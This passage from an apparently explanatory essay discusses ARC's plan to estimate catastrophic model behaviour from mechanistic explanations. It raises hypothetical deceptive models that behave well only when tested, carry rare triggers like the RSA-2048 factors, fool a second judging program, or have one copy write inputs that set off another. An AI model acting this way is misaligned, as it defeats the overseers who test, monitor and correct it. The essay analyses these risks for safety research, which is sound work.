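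The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't require that the algorithm can check whether an explanation is true. Training might, for example, pick the unluckiest of many random networks. A program that monitored training could report this, but nobody could quickly confirm it from the final weights. ARC instead requires the estimates to be accurate on average over many training runs. This tests the method that produces the explanations, but not any particular claim in them.

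Critics, including a former ARC researcher, have also pointed out that some facts have no explanation inside a network. A model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the reasons for that lie in American politics. An explanation has to take such facts for granted. But if it can also take for granted that the model behaves well whenever people test it, it doesn't have to explain why, which is the most important question.

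The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes treating the data differently from the model. It argues that training has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the outside world in that way. Researchers can therefore learn about the data from samples, as long as they analyse the model mechanistically. An explanation can treat "Obama follows Barack" as a basic fact about the data because it is simple, but it shouldn't do the same with "The model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

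This distinction gets weaker as models produce more of the data. People paste chatbot answers into their questions, and AI agents read messages from other agents. Sampling can still measure how common such text is, but we can no longer safely assume that nothing has optimised it. If one copy of a model writes another copy's inputs, rare triggers might appear much more often than in text written by people.

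Some triggers would be too rare to estimate directly. ARC imagines a model that becomes dangerous only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number used to test code-breaking. The chance that a random input contains them is far smaller than the error of any realistic estimate. ARC plans to search for kinds of inputs that make catastrophes likely, including inputs that nobody knows how to produce. This is much harder than estimating an average over random numbers.

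Finally, someone has to define a catastrophe. ARC assumes that a second program could judge the model's outputs, but a cleverer model might fool it. To address this, ARC proposes flagging outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason. Winer writes that he can't begin to say how this would work, that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. So even if ARC could match sampling for every trained network, most of the argument that this would make models safe would still be missing.

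### Is it still an explanation?

By Lee's definition, an explanation has to be short, so a file as long as the network's weights doesn't qualify. Unlike a trace, ARC's explanations would cover inputs nobody has run, but people would find them just as hard to read. ARC seems to accept this, since it calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

That may be enough for someone deciding whether to release a model. If the file leads to a reliable estimate of how often the model will cause serious harm, they can use the estimate without reading the file. But the file would be useless to CK, who couldn't get a phone contract, because it wouldn't give her a reason she could dispute.

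People also accept the four-colour theorem without reading the computer's part of the proof, but a proof checker has confirmed every step. A heuristic estimate has no such guarantee, so people's only reason to trust it would be that similar estimates had been right before.

Scoring an explanation without a human reader still takes human judgement, because someone has to choose the inputs, the quantity to estimate and the computing budget. The contest organisers made such a choice when they switched to wider, shallower networks.

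The judge also has to decide what counts as a coincidence. Counting one bit for the final OR gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. If a judge expected three OR gates for every AND gate, the full explanation of the circuit would take about 25 bits instead of 23, a small change. But the two middle explanations are less than a tenth of a bit apart, so a different assumption could easily reverse their order.

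The same sort of judgement affects ARC's estimates. Many of its algorithms add up terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that a smart gambler with limited computing power would see no connection between them. Winer accepts that reasonable people can disagree about this. Two judges who disagree about whether two fairly common conditions are independent can run the network many times to see who is right. But if they disagree about the three conditions for a catastrophe, and one of them thinks its probability is 10^−18, they may never see a case that settles it.
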